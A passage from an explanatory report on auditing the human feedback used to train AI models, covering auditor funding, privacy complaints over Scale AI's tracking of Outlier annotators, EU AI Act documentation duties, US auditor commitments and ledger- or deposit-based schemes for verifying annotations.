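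Developers could instead pay into a common fund, which a regulator would use to pay auditors it assigns at random. Auditors would then lose no business by writing a damning report. However, auditors assigned this way may know less about a company's systems, and developers may hesitate to show training details to a firm that also audits their rivals. Developers would still control the records, so auditors would need the right to choose which ones to see.

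### Tracking on Outlier

Auditing annotators can mean watching them closely. On 27 October, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, the US company behind the annotation platform Outlier (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, who write prompts and rank answers. noyb lists Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government among Scale AI's customers.

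Of the five complaints made under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, two went to the Austrian authority and one each to the authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead. Each complaint represents one worker and alleges that Scale AI put advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, required repeated biometric checks by the identity-verification firm Persona, and failed to answer workers' requests for their own data.

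EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a recording of one Dutch worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory and four others. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input, with requests going out every few seconds. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which cites Reuters, the research group DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session.

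Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. The company said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses its tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A spokesperson also described a separate opt-in tool that records workers' time and screen activity on some projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reported on 3 November that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

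Much of the dispute is about consent. EU law requires consent to be freely given, and it is doubtful that a worker can freely refuse if refusing means losing the work.

Some of this monitoring could improve feedback. Veselovsky and colleagues used keystroke records to estimate how many workers had relied on a language model. A replay could show that someone never scrolled to the end of an answer, but not whether they thought about what was on the screen. There is also no obvious reason why checking quality would require a connection to LinkedIn. Golden questions and repeated pairs test the work itself and record much less about the worker.

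Close monitoring can also make the records worse. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), based on Reddit posts and interviews with workers in various sectors, found that people's responses to surveillance include technical workarounds. The television writer who stopped Mercor's clock used a similar workaround.

### Do current duties cover feedback?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this must describe the type and origin of the training data, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered the data, and how the developer looks for bias. That should include preference labels, since they are training data, although the annex doesn't mention them by name. Developers must also explain their main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise. This should cover a decision to train on thumbs-up clicks, but the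 annex doesn't clearly require developers to disclose the exact weight given to those clicks.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. In its documentation form, developers describe the methods and resources they used to annotate data. Neither the annex nor the form specifically covers annotators' pay or time limits.

Most of this documentation isn't public. Developers provide it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and officials have to protect trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose a systemic risk. So EU officials can request much of what Casper and colleagues wanted disclosed, but users and independent researchers can't.

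The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may hire auditors before they know what the standards require. The commitments are voluntary, and whether they cover feedback data will depend on those standards and on each auditor's contract. For example, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI ran its sycophancy test before every release without asking how much users' clicks counted in training.

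### Ledgers, deposits and reputations

Some researchers want to replace the trusted auditor with a network of participants who check one another. Alsagheer and colleagues propose recruiting and ranking annotators through decentralised organisations, with a reputation for each annotator and an audit trail on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Automatic contracts would pay annotators and remove those who are consistently biased. The paper doesn't test the proposal.

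*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers a more developed design, and data annotation is one of its four proposed uses. Programs, language models and human experts vote on whether each part of a piece of work is sound. They put down deposits that they can lose, and a ledger records every decision. The researchers prove that honest voters profit and malicious ones lose money, and that the system reaches correct decisions even when 30% of participants are adversarial.

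Huang and colleagues report 72.4% accuracy, 4 to 18% above the alternatives they tested, and say the system withstands 20% corruption. These results are mainly evidence about checking a model's reasoning. In the paper's opening example, two models calculate the same correct stroke-risk score for a 58-year-old patient, but one has confused his age with other numbers. An expert can point to that error, whereas a choice between two condolence messages may not involve any error.

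Voting then has the same problem as other payments for agreement. Suppose five raters vote on each pair, those on the losing side forfeit a deposit, and 80% of raters prefer warm replies. An honest rater who prefers curt replies will lose 82% of the votes, compared with 3% for one who prefers warm replies. If all five instead submit the same chatbot's choice, nobody loses a deposit, and the ledger permanently records that choice as the raters' unanimous verdict.

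Deposits make penalties easier to collect. But the $180 penalty in the inspection example is twelve hours' pay for someone who earns $15 an hour, so requiring it in advance would keep out many of the people who now do this work. If the operator keeps forfeited deposits, it also profits from finding fault.

The argument for reputation scores is stronger. Projects often end within days, so annotators have little to lose by working carelessly. A record that followed them between vendors would make careful work valuable beyond a single project. But people with bad scores could open new accounts unless the platform verified their identity, using the kind of checks that noyb is challenging. A permanent ledger of workers' mistakes would also be hard to reconcile with the right to erasure in EU privacy law.

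The simplest part of these proposals doesn't need a blockchain. Each week, a developer could send an outside auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its label files, signal weights and test results. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, and it reveals practically nothing about their contents. If a court or regulator later asked what the company knew before a release, the auditor could confirm that the files the company handed over hadn't changed since it sent the fingerprint. The fingerprint can't show whether annotators labelled carefully or the developer chose sensible weights.
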